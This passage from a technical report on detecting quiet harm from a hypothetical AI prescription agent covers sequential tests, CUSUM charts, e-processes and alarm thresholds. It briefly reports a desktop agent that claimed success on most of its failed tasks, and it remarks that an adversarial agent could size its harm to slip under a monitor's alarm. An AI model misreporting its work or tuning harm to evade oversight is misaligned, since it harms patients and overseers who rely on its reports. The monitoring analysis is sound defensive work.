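| Another AI model | Cheap, and can work alongside the agent | It may share the agent's faults, and its developer may change it |
| Human staff | Their faults are less likely to match the agent's | They are expensive, and usually get the harder cases |
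| A held-back group, such as one clinic that doesn't use the agent | Shows what happens without the agent | Its patients may differ, and it may be too small |

A second model can judge the agent's decisions or replace the agent for some patients, but only replacement produces outcomes to compare. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having AI judges re-score a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases to reveal whether the judge has changed. Those old cases can't show whether the judge is reliable on today's patients, so clinicians should review new cases as well. Even then, agreement between judge and agent is poor evidence of safety if the judge's scoring rules overlook the harm.

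Human staff may also become a less independent comparison as they start to use AI. Matching their results doesn't show that the agent is safe, because the staff could be making the same mistakes.

Lausanne's comparison wards were a held-back group that didn't use the programme. Deaths among patients whom the AI classified as having sepsis fell on the wards that used the programme but not on the comparison wards. This makes a hospital-wide improvement a less likely explanation for the fall. But the abstract describes a before-and-after study without random assignment, so something else about those wards could explain the difference.

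Withholding the AI from some patients also means they lose out if it is helping. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, studied this trade-off for risk scores that guide treatment. A larger held-back group gives cleaner data for updating the score but leaves more patients without its benefit. They prove that, with a well-chosen group size, the total burden grows no faster than the population to the power of two-thirds. Serving eight times as many patients would then create about four times the total burden, so the burden per patient falls as a system grows.

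### Random assignment

Randomly assigning patients to the agent or the comparator gives the best comparison. In the frailty example, both groups would contain about 16% frail patients, and both would have a rate of about 1.2% if the agent were harmless. Random assignment also balances every other risk factor, including unknown ones, and removes the effect of seasons and changes in hospital practice. Risk adjustment can still correct for chance differences and make the comparison more precise, but the result no longer depends on having the right model.

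Hospitals can rarely assign patients to surgeons this way, because surgeons specialise, patients and their doctors have preferences, and emergencies go to whoever is on duty. Ansari and colleagues point out that once an AI tool becomes part of standard care, withholding it at random may put patients at risk. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run AI systems, also notes ethical and regulatory limits on untreated groups. The ethical objection is weaker for the prescription agent, because patients in the comparison group would still have a doctor renew their prescriptions.

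Without random assignment, even a large trial can be hard to interpret. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 hospital patients for whom an AI had raised an alert. Among patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But the clinicians chose whom to reassess. The study's definition also seems to count patients whose hearts stopped before anyone arrived as not having received a prompt response, which would make a prompt response look more effective than it was.

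Researchers have tested some deployed AI systems by random assignment. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial that individually randomised 15,965 patients. For half of them, doctors received an AI's reading of the patient's electrocardiogram and a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others.

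The closest recent example to the prescription agent is a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a system based on GPT-4o that read a clinician's notes during a consultation and offered advice (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomised 103 clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who used the AI for one patient might apply what they had learned from it to the next. Staff who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned on days 3 and 14 to ask what had happened.

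Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, though that difference could easily have been due to chance. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because each clinic's patients were split so unevenly between the groups. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. With only 103 clinicians to assign, randomisation hadn't balanced the groups well, so risk adjustment was still needed.

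The trial found no sign that the AI caused harm, but it couldn't rule out rare harms. Only 31 patients in the main comparison died or were hospitalized, and the paper reports an estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The result also applies only to the version of the AI that was tested.

An operator that can't split patients or staff into groups can stagger the launch instead. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, hospitals switch to the new system one after another in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes such a trial, which ran in four South Korean hospitals from April 2025 to March 2026, with results due in 2027. Once every hospital has switched, however, the operator has no comparison group for detecting a fault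 in a later update.

### What it would take for the prescription agent

Randomly assigning patients should be easier with an AI agent than with a surgeon. Software can send each request to the agent or to a doctor by lottery, and the agent has no preferred specialty or shift pattern to disrupt. The lottery must run outside the agent and before the agent sees the request, or the agent could pass its sickest patients to the doctors. Each patient should be counted in the group the lottery chose, even if the agent later hands the case over.

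The larger obstacle is the number of patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives about 20,900 per group to distinguish 1% from 1.2%, but a trial of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual formula is:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.012, this comes to about 42,700 per group, or 85 days of requests. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise to only 1.1% would take about 163,000 per group.

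The operator could send fewer patients to doctors, but the trial would take longer. The table shows the effect if the agent's true rate is 1.2%.

| Share sent to doctors | Days of requests needed | Patients handled by doctors | Excess visits among the agent's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85 | 43,000 | 85 |
| 20% | 126 | 25,000 | 200 |
| 10% | 220 | 22,000 | 400 |
| 5% | 413 | 21,000 | 780 |

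In each case the last results arrive 30 days later. If a renewal takes a doctor five minutes, an even split would need about 42 hours of doctors' time a day, while sending only 10% of renewals to doctors would need about eight hours. But the smaller doctors' share lets a harmful agent cause more than four times as many excess visits before the trial ends. Neither split is realistic for a small service. At the request rate Nonalgorithmic gives for the Utah pilot, a trial with an even split would take about 28 years.

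The operator could avoid the cost of doctors by using the agent's previous version as the comparator. For a few months after each major update, it could send half the requests to each version. Comparing the outcomes would reveal a fault introduced by the update, but not one that both versions share.

If the operator were certain that the expected rate was 1%, it would need only about 20,500 of the agent's own cases, or three weeks of requests, for the same 80% chance of detecting the rise. It therefore makes sense to use both methods. A risk-adjusted chart would cover all the agent's patients and give the faster warning, while doctors would permanently handle a random 10% of requests to check the expected rate. In a year the doctors would see 36,500 patients, about 365 of whom would go to hospital. That is enough to estimate the expected rate to within about a tenth of its value, and so to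 detect a baseline as badly out of date as the one at St George's.

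## Scoring each case: the sequential test and the cumulative sum chart

Once every patient has an expected probability, the operator can score each outcome. A hospital visit scores above zero and a good outcome scores below zero, and the score is further from zero when the outcome is stronger evidence for or against harm.

### From an outcome to a score

The designer first chooses how large an increase in risk the chart should look for. *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016) expresses this increase as an odds ratio, R. A patient with a 1% risk has odds of 1 to 99. If harm doubles the odds, R is 2 and the patient's odds become 2 to 99, which is a probability of 2/101, or 1.98%. Doubling the odds almost doubles a small probability, but it never pushes a large one above 100%. A 60% risk becomes 75%, whereas doubling the probability itself would give 120%.

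In general, if the expected probability is p, a harmful unit's probability is Rp / (1 − p + Rp), as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance*, set out. Dividing this by p gives the likelihood ratio for a bad outcome. The same steps for a good outcome divide (1 − p) / (1 − p + Rp) by 1 − p. The scores are the natural logarithms of the two ratios, which let the chart add where it would otherwise have to multiply:

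- bad outcome: log[R / (1 − p + Rp)]
- good outcome: log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

For a patient with a 1% risk and R = 2, a hospital visit scores +0.683 and a good outcome scores −0.010. One visit therefore cancels out about 69 patients who stay well. The scores for the three patients from the risk model are:

| Patient | Expected probability | Score if the patient stays well | Score after a hospital visit |
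|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50, neither condition | 0.4% | −0.004 | +0.689 |
| Aged 70, heart failure | 1.5% | −0.015 | +0.678 |
| Aged 80, heart failure and a recent hospital stay | 6.3% | −0.061 | +0.632 |

The visits score almost the same, so most of the risk adjustment comes from the good outcomes. The agent gets 15 times as much credit when the 80-year-old stays well as when the 50-year-old does.

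The operator should score each day's patients together, once their 30 days are up. If it scored visits as they happened but good outcomes only a month later, the total would rise in the first weeks even if the agent were harmless.

### Wald's test and its two limits

Wald's SPRT adds up these scores until the total crosses an upper limit, when it labels the agent harmful, or a lower limit, when it labels the agent normal. The limits depend on the error rates the designer will accept. If the designer accepts mislabeling 1% of normal agents and 1% of harmful ones, the limits are about +4.6 and −4.6, the natural logarithms of 99 and 1/99.

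For every 1,000 patients, the total falls by about 3.0 on average for a normal agent and rises by about 3.8 for one that doubles the odds. The test therefore needs roughly 1,500 patients to conclude that a normal agent is normal and 1,200 to conclude that a harmful one is harmful. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates would need about 3,200. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer cases on average, whether the agent is normal or harmful. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof requires independent cases that all follow the same distribution. In 1981 Tze Leung Lai showed that the result still holds approximately for more varied data, provided the permitted error rates are very small.

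The SPRT would suit a trial of a new model version, because it can end with a finding that the version is normal.

### Why Page reset the total to zero

The test would be slow to detect new harm if the operator used it for permanent monitoring by ignoring the lower limit and continuing to add scores. After a normal year, the total would be about −1,100. If the agent then began to double the odds, the total would take about 290 days just to return to zero.

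Page's CUSUM chart avoids this with one change to the arithmetic:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score)

This is equivalent to running one SPRT after another, each with a lower limit of zero. The table shows results for 214 patients, each with a 1% risk, with and without the reset.

| Patients | Outcome | Total without a reset | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–150 | All stay well | −1.49 | 0 |
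| 151 | Hospital visit | −0.81 | 0.68 |
| 152–181 | All stay well | −1.11 | 0.38 |
| 182 | Hospital visit | −0.42 | 1.07 |
| 183–202 | All stay well | −0.62 | 0.87 |
| 203 | Hospital visit | 0.06 | 1.55 |
| 204–213 | All stay well | −0.04 | 1.45 |
| 214 | Hospital visit | 0.64 | 2.14 |

Four of the last 64 patients went to hospital, when a normal agent would average 0.64. Without the reset, the good start offsets most of this evidence. The total then ends at 0.64, so the whole record is only 1.9 times as probable if the agent is harmful as if it is normal. The CUSUM total is higher, at 2.14 (a ratio of 8.5), because it covers only the patients since the chart last stood at zero.

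*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) shows that the reset has the same effect as trying every possible start date for the harm and keeping the one that gives the highest total. Good results from before the harm began therefore can't hide it. But a ratio of 8.5 on a CUSUM chart is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the worst-looking stretch of cases, and the alarm threshold has to allow for that.

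### What Moustakides proved

Page devised the chart by intuition, and it took another three decades to prove that it was the best possible. In 1971 Gary Lorden compared all the rules that run for at least a given average time before a false alarm. He judged each by its worst-case detection delay, the average delay when the harm begins at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable run of earlier results. For a CUSUM chart, this worst case occurs when the total is zero. Lorden proved that the CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay as false alarms become very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that it achieves the shortest delay exactly, at any false-alarm rate.

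The proof assumes that cases are independent and that they all follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. For the prescription agent, that would mean that every patient had the same, correctly estimated risk and that the harm multiplied the odds by exactly R. Steiner and Woodall think the chart is probably close to optimal when risks vary, and Lai proved a version for varied and dependent data that holds as false alarms become rare. Independence is still a concern because a flu outbreak or a heatwave could send many patients to hospital in the same week.

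A poor risk model also slows the chart down. Li and colleagues simulated patients whose true risk depended on their characteristics in a way that a standard logistic model couldn't represent. A chart based on that model took 177 patients on average to detect a doubling of the odds, compared with 123 for a chart based on a more flexible model. When the standard model was correct, the two charts were about equally fast.

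The choice of R matters even more for quiet harm. With R = 2 and an expected rate of 1%, the total tends to rise only if the actual rate is above about 1.44%. If the faulty update raises the rate to 1.2%, the total still tends to fall, by about 1.6 a day, and only a run of bad luck will set off the alarm. With R = 1.2, a visit scores +0.180 and a good outcome −0.002, so the total tends to rise by about 0.19 a day under the same fault. However, this chart responds more slowly to serious harm. If the odds doubled, it would rise by 1.6 a day, compared with 3.8 for the R = 2 chart. R = 2 is a common choice in surgery, but it is a poor one for an operator worried about a rise of a fifth.

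### The chart that surgeons find easier to read

A CUSUM total of 2.14 means little to most surgeons, so many use the *variable life-adjusted display* (VLAD) instead, a running total of expected minus observed deaths. If a patient with a 10% risk survives, the line rises by 0.1, and if the patient dies, it falls by 0.9. A line at +3 means three fewer deaths than expected. A similar line for the 214 patients in the table would climb to +1.5 and then drop to −1.86.

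The VLAD has no reset, so a surgeon can build up credit. Its usual limits also widen as cases accumulate, which makes a late decline harder to detect. Steiner and Woodall compared it with the CUSUM in four scenarios from an earlier VLAD paper. They set R at 2 and chose CUSUM limits that gave a normal surgeon about 1,300 patients between false alarms. They then simulated 10,000 CUSUM charts per scenario and took the VLAD figures from the earlier paper. The table shows the share of charts beyond the limit at a given patient.

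| Expected death rate | Actual death rate | CUSUM limit | Checked at patient | VLAD | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.9 | 200 | 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 2% from the start | 1.7 | 50 | 8% | 5% |
| 1% | 2% from the start | 1.7 | 200 | 21% | 32% |
| 10% | 10%, except that patients 94–99 all die | 3.4 | 100 | 32% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% for 100 patients, then 12.5% | 3.4 | 200 | 7% | 12% |

Because of the reset, the CUSUM was certain to signal by the end of the run of six deaths, whatever had happened to the first 93 patients. Its total can't have been below zero when the run began, and each death added 0.598, so the six deaths raised it to at least 3.59, above the limit of 3.4. The same deaths lowered the VLAD line by 5.4, but the line crossed its limit only if the surgeon's earlier results had left it low enough.

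The VLAD did slightly better than the CUSUM in the first 50 patients when the death rate had doubled from the start. Neither chart was good at detecting the rise from 10% to 12.5%, and designing the CUSUM for that smaller rise would have increased its detection rate only from 12% to 15%. Steiner helped invent the risk-adjusted CUSUM, so he wasn't neutral, but the arithmetic of the six deaths is easy to check. The detection rates were low mostly because 200 patients provide little evidence. A surgeon may need a year or more to treat that many, while the prescription agent handles that many in about five hours.

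Steiner and Woodall's compromise is to show surgeons the VLAD and run the CUSUM in the background to generate alarms. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the VLAD's inventors, had recommended the same thing.

Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, combine the two in one chart. The plotted line shows observed minus expected events, so it rises when results are worse than expected. Two CUSUMs run in the background, one to detect a doubling of the adverse event rate and the other to detect a halving. When either raises an alarm, the software colours the line back to the point where that CUSUM was last at zero, red for deterioration or green for improvement. It also shows the number of excess or avoided events in that stretch.

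Researchers tried the chart on the records of 45 surgeons in Lyon. One digestive surgeon finished 145 operations with 2.5 fewer major adverse events than expected, but the chart marked two bad stretches, operations 41–52 and 67–90, with about five excess events in total. Better stretches before and after had offset them. Two of the improvements began around the surgeon's return from holiday, which is a plausible lead but could easily be a coincidence. The counts for these stretches are probably exaggerated, because the software marks a stretch only when its results look extreme.

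The same design would suit the prescription agent's operator. A manager can understand "60 more hospital visits than expected since March" without knowing what a likelihood ratio is. Cordier and colleagues acknowledge that their chart doesn't show how close the hidden CUSUM is to an alarm, so the operator's statisticians should keep the ordinary CUSUM as well.

### Evidence that stays valid whenever someone looks

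Every CUSUM chart eventually raises a false alarm, and it can come early. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner ran simulations based on British heart surgery in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts* (2011). When the real change came late, as many as 70% of the charts had already raised a false alarm. They recommend other methods where false alarms have serious consequences.

An *e-process* can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets that the agent is harmful. After each patient, the gambler's money is multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For R = 2 and a patient with a 1% risk, this ratio is 1.98 after a hospital visit and 0.99 after a good outcome. If the agent is normal, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 1.98 + 0.99 × 0.99, which is 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit, whenever they stop.

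An e-process is any running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose average, if the agent is normal, is at most 1 at any stopping time. A 1939 result by Jean Ville limits the chance of a false alarm. If the agent is normal, the chance that the measure ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts and however often someone checks. The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is itself an e-process, as *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points out.

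The simplest e-process has the same weakness as a total without a reset, because after a good year the gambler has almost nothing left to bet with. One remedy is to divide the original £1 among many bets that begin on different days. Suppose the bet that begins on day k gets £1/(k(k + 1)), so that the stakes never add up to more than £1. A bet that begins after a year gets about £1/134,000. Making up for that small stake takes about three extra days of patients if the odds have doubled, but about two months if the rate has risen only to 1.2%.

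Tests on AI systems show that an e-process can limit false alarms but can be slower than other methods to detect some changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitored AI models that grade other systems' answers. A common rolling significance test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another, while an e-process kept false alarms within its limit. A calibrated method related to the CUSUM also limited false alarms but missed a subtle real change. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) built an e-process to check whether a model's stated probabilities remain accurate. It detected about as many changes as the best existing methods but took much longer when the change affected only some kinds of input.

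The CUSUM is the better everyday alarm for the prescription agent because the operator can investigate a false alarm with modest effort. An e-process would be more useful if a regulator had to decide whether to withdraw the agent permanently, because the company could not object that the regulator had kept checking until the figures looked bad.

### Sequential tests on AI agents

Most sequential tests on AI agents judge one run (a single attempt at a task) at a time. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a second model that rates the agent's progress after each step. It uses past runs to estimate how those ratings differ between successes and failures, then converts a new run's ratings into a likelihood ratio. On questions that require several facts, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. The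 raw ratings alone caught 84% of failing runs but flagged 60% of successful ones. On mathematics problems, with a permitted rate of 30%, *E-valuator* stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

In theory, Ville's limit would have worked without further calibration, but a version of it produced more false alarms than permitted on some datasets because the software had only estimated the likelihood ratios. Outcome monitoring has the same weakness, since a wrong expected rate invalidates any guarantee about false alarms.

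*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies a CUSUM chart to an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures. The chart adds up signs of trouble such as unusual screen changes, heavy output and phrases like "not working". With a permitted false alarm rate of 10%, the chart caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and flagged 6.6% of successful runs.

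The monitor caught none of the failures on document and media-player tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently with the wrong result. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false alarm rate tripled, so an operator would need to recalibrate the monitor after each major update. Kumar and colleagues guarantee the false alarm rate but not detection, and they make no claim about agents that try to evade the monitor.

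A single run doesn't always need a sequential test. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, raised an alarm when a safety rating fell below a fixed threshold calibrated on past examples. This was competitive with E-valuator and gave earlier warnings. The quality of the rating mattered more than the choice of alarm rule. With a rating model trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset, while with a general-purpose safety model it caught fewer than 80% in another. On mathematics problems, it caught over 90% of one model's wrong answers with ratings from a specialised model, compared with about half with the answering model's own confidence.

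A fixed threshold works here because runs are short and a bad run often looks bad. Quiet harm does not look bad, so these monitors would have little to detect. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a measure poorly matched to the change may have almost no power to detect it, and this applies to outcome charts too.

An operator could also combine the two approaches by tracking the number of single-run alarms on a CUSUM chart. Suppose a monitor flags 42.3% of failed runs and 6.6% of successful ones, as CURA did. If the failure rate rose from 10% to 20%, the share of flagged runs would rise from about 10.2% to 13.7%. At 1,000 runs a day, that is 35 extra flags a day, or more than three standard deviations, and the operator would see them the same day instead of a month later. This would help only with failures that leave a trace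 in the run, so the operator would still need to count the hospital visits.

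## Setting the alarm threshold: detection delay against false alarms

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running total reaches a threshold, h. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, but a harmful agent handles more patients before the alarm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) advises organisations that run AI systems to minimise the average time to detection and to define how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate, but these aims conflict when the chart and the supply of data are fixed.

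### Two formulas for the trade

Let m₀ be the average score per case while the agent is normal, which is negative, and m₁ the average score per case once harm has begun, which is positive. If the chart is tuned to the harm that actually occurs, then approximately:

- cases until a false alarm = (e^h − h − 1) / |m₀|
- cases from the start of harm to the alarm = (h − 1 + e^−h) / m₁

*Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) gives both as exact results for a total that moves continuously instead of in jumps. The second is roughly h divided by m₁, because the total has to climb to h and gains m₁ per case. Resetting the total to zero cancels early good luck, which shortens the climb by about 1. The second result is also a worst case, since it assumes that the total was at zero when the harm began.

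As the threshold h rises, the time between false alarms grows much faster than the detection delay. A normal agent's total tends to fall, so only a chance run of bad outcomes can raise it to h, and such runs become exponentially rarer as h rises. Adding 0.69 to a high threshold roughly doubles the time between false alarms but adds only a fixed number of cases to the delay.

For the prescription agent, suppose harm doubles the odds of a hospital visit, raising the risk from 1% to 1.98%. The scores worked out earlier for that case give m₀ = −0.00302 and m₁ = 0.00378. Suppose also that the operator will accept one false alarm in about 326,000 cases, or 326 days. Then e^h − h − 1 must equal 326,000 × 0.00302, about 984, so h is about 6.9. The delay is 5.9 / 0.00378, or about 1,560 cases. Each of those patients' risk of a hospital visit is 0.98 percentage points higher, so the agent causes about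 15 excess visits before the alarm is raised. Doubling the time between false alarms would add about 180 cases to the delay and fewer than two excess visits.

### Why moderate harm does the most damage

The next table shows the same calculation for other sizes of harm. The chart is retuned for each size, and the false alarm interval stays at 326,000 cases. These figures come from applying the two formulas to the invented agent, not from a published study.

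| Rise in the odds | Rate of hospital visits | Threshold h | Cases until the alarm | Excess visits until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.52 | 230,000 | 23 |
| 2% | 1.02% | 0.95 | 171,000 | 34 |
| 6% | 1.06% | 2.17 | 74,000 | 44 |
| 10% | 1.10% | 2.95 | 42,000 | 41 |
| 20% | 1.20% | 4.13 | 17,000 | 34 |
| 50% | 1.49% | 5.74 | 4,500 | 22 |
| 100% | 1.98% | 6.90 | 1,560 | 15 |

A 10% rise in the odds takes 27 times as long to detect as a doubling and causes nearly three times as many excess visits before the alarm. This is because the harm per case falls in proportion to the size of the effect, but the evidence per case falls with its square. If the effect halves, each case carries a quarter of the evidence, so the alarm takes up to four times as long and the total harm can double.

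That pattern stops at a rise of about 6%, where the excess before an alarm peaks at about 44 visits. Below that, most alarms would have come anyway. A normal agent's chart raises an alarm every 326 days on average, and a 1% rise in the odds only shortens that to 230 days. The excess before an alarm is then 23 visits, but the lower figure is not reassuring, because investigators would probably treat the alarm as chance and the agent would go on causing about 36 excess visits a year.

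The height of the peak depends on the false alarm interval. If T is the number of cases between false alarms and p is the expected rate, the worst case is about:

excess harms = 0.77 × √(T × p × (1 − p))

An operator that wanted four times as long between false alarms, about three and a half years, would therefore double the worst case to about 87 excess visits. For a large effect the price of a longer interval is small, but for a subtle one it is substantial. (An adversarial agent could choose the size of its harm with this in mind.)

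### How far to trust the numbers

On the chart for doubled odds, one hospital visit adds 0.683 to the total at once, so the total usually lands above the threshold instead of exactly on it. This *overshoot* makes false alarms rarer than the formula predicts. For a chart tuned to doubled odds, with a 1% risk and a threshold of 1.7, the formula gives a false alarm about every 920 patients, while Steiner and Woodall put the interval at roughly 1,300. If the prescription agent's operator corrected for overshoot, the threshold for doubled odds would fall from 6.9 to about 6.7, with almost no change in the delay. On the chart for a 10% rise, each visit adds only 0.094, so the correction hardly matters.

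*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) proves that the average time to a false alarm always exceeds e^h cases, a bound that needs no correction. With h at 6.9, the bound is about 990 cases, or one day's patients. It is of little use when bad outcomes are rare, because the actual interval is more than 300 times as long.

The average time to a false alarm can also mislead, because false alarms arrive irregularly and a few very long waits pull the average up. With an average of 326 days, about half of all normal agents would have a false alarm within 226 days, and about a quarter would have one within 90. An operator is therefore likely to see a false alarm from a normal agent in its first year.

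For that reason Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, prefer to fix the probability of a false alarm over a set number of cases. Their method, for hospitals in Bavaria, is simple enough for any operator to copy:

1. Simulate many sequences of outcomes for a unit that is performing normally.
2. Run a CUSUM with no threshold on each sequence and note the highest total it reaches.
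3. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, set the threshold at the level that only 5% of those highest totals exceed.

The method needs a reasonable number of cases. The typical small hospital in Hubig and colleagues' study had seven relevant patients a year. For low-risk patients at such a hospital, the simulated threshold was zero, so the chart raised an alarm at every observation. Most charts for small hospitals also failed to detect a real deterioration within a year. The prescription agent handles seven patients in about ten minutes, so its operator can simulate a threshold without either problem.

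The simulation should use the agent's own patients, because *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* finds that the mix of patients can strongly affect how often false alarms occur. If the service starts serving nursing homes, the operator should recalculate both the threshold and the expected number of visits.

The formulas also assume that the operator tuned the chart to the true size of the harm. If the chart is tuned to doubled odds but the faulty update raises the rate only to 1.2%, detection takes about 35,000 cases instead of 17,000, with about 70 excess visits instead of 34. The opposite mistake does less harm. A chart tuned to a rate of 1.2% would need about 2,500 cases to detect doubled odds instead of 1,560, which adds about ten excess visits.

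Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, found the same asymmetry when they simulated hospitals whose failure rates had risen. They compared a chart tuned to a 40% rise with one tuned to an 80% rise, both set to average 15 years between false alarms. When the true rise was 20%, the first chart took 409 days on average to detect it and the second took 639. When the rate had tripled, the first took 75 days and the second 65. A third chart, which estimates the size of the rise from the data, took 480 days for the 20% rise and 52 for the tripling, so it suits an operator who doesn't know how large a rise to expect.

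### Waiting for the outcomes

A better test can detect harm much sooner. To get about one false alarm in 300 days, the nightly test on the prescription agent's daily count would need a limit of 20 visits. It would then need about 49 days' worth of patients to detect a rise to 1.2%, while the CUSUM needs 17. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated charts of unnecessary bone scans. A chart that judged each period separately took 23 quarters on average to detect a change, two CUSUM charts took about seven, and a moving average that gives recent results more weight took 5.5.

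All of these delays count only the cases needed, not the time their results take to arrive. *The STRAND Chart* explains that risk-adjusted charts usually include an outcome only after a fixed number of days has passed since treatment, typically 30 in heart surgery. The prescription agent's chart has the same lag. If an update doubles the odds, the agent causes about 9.8 excess visits per day of renewals, or 294 over 30 days. With the 15 from the test itself, the total is about 309.

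Even a perfect test that detected harm from the first completed record would prevent only 15 of the 309 excess visits. Getting the results in 20 days instead of 30 would prevent 98. For smaller effects, a larger share of the excess visits occurs while the evidence accumulates. A 10% rise in the odds causes about 41 in that period and 30 more during the lag. With the lag included, the total keeps rising with the size of the effect instead of peaking at moderate harm.

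Thirty days is short by the standards of health care. German hospitals submit each year's quality data by the end of the following February, so a year and a half can pass between an event and any response, according to Hubig and colleagues. In England, researchers at Imperial College London have sent hospitals monthly alerts about high death rates since 2007. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports a median of 15 weeks between a chart crossing its threshold and the letter to the hospital. At the prescription agent's volume, 15 weeks of doubled odds would mean about 1,030 excess visits.

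Using partial results can shorten the lag. A chart can count a failure on the day it happens if it also gives credit for every day that each of the other patients stays well. Gomon and colleagues tried this on hip replacements at 97 Dutch hospitals, where the usual outcome measure is whether the implant fails within a year. They looked at hospitals that the registry's annual comparison had flagged within three years. An ordinary CUSUM flagged them a median of nine months earlier than the annual comparison, and two continuous charts, which use partial results, gained a further seven and nine months. The continuous charts missed two of the hospitals and flagged one or two that the annual comparison hadn't, and nobody knew which hospitals had a problem. Even so, much of the gain is to be expected, because an ordinary chart can't use an operation until a year after it.

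If the prescription agent's excess visits were spread evenly over the 30 days and hospitals reported them immediately, this kind of chart could detect doubled odds after roughly ten days. By then there would have been about 100 excess visits instead of 309. The operator would need daily data from hospitals, and getting it may be harder than any of the statistical work.

A monitor can also track a proxy that changes sooner than the outcome. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested such proxies on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset, with simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. The proxies detected every artificial change that altered the transactions' recorded features, but none that altered only how those features related to fraud. A monitor that checked only patients' characteristics would have a similar problem if a prescription agent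 started making worse decisions about the same kinds of patient.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same detection theory to AI agents in finance. It gives the delay as the logarithm of 1 over the permitted false alarm level, divided by the information gained at each check, so halving the time between checks halves the delay, but only if each check brings new evidence. Checking the prescription agent's chart twice a day would shorten the delay by a few hours at most, because the records would still be a month old.

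### Seven alarm rules on one unit's record

In September 2000 St George's Hospital in London suspended its heart transplant programme over concern about rising deaths. Newspapers reported that 80% of the last ten patients had died, more than five times the national average. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven alarm rules to all 371 of the hospital's transplants since 1986 to find when each would have raised an alarm. Within 30 days of their transplant, 79 patients (21%) had died, against a benchmark of 15%.

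| Rule | First alarm, at operation | Chance of a false alarm over the series | In alarm at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate significantly different from 15% | 16 | 17% | Yes |
| Death rate significantly above 20% | 19 | 28% | No |
| SPRT, 15% against 20% | 56 | 5% | Yes |
| CUSUM, 15% target | 57 | 11% | Yes |
| Change from the unit's own earlier death rate | 104 | 25% | No |
| Five deaths in a row | 230 | 2.3% | No |
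| Eight deaths in any ten operations | 230 | 0.2% | No |

The alarm at operation 104 was for an improvement. Among the other six rules, the two that signaled first had a 17% and a 28% chance of a false alarm, and the two least prone to false alarms didn't signal until operation 230. The SPRT and the CUSUM fell in between. This is only one record, and its early death rates were very high (half of patients in 1988 died), so it can't establish which rule is best in general. It does show how much the verdict depends on the rule, since three rules were in alarm at the end of the series and four were not.

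The paper's figure of 29 operations for the CUSUM's average delay when the death rate rises from 15% to 20% can't be right. With the settings shown, the CUSUM takes at least 12 deaths to reach the threshold from zero, and 29 operations at a 20% death rate would produce about six. The two formulas suggest a delay of roughly 250 operations, which would have taken this unit several years.

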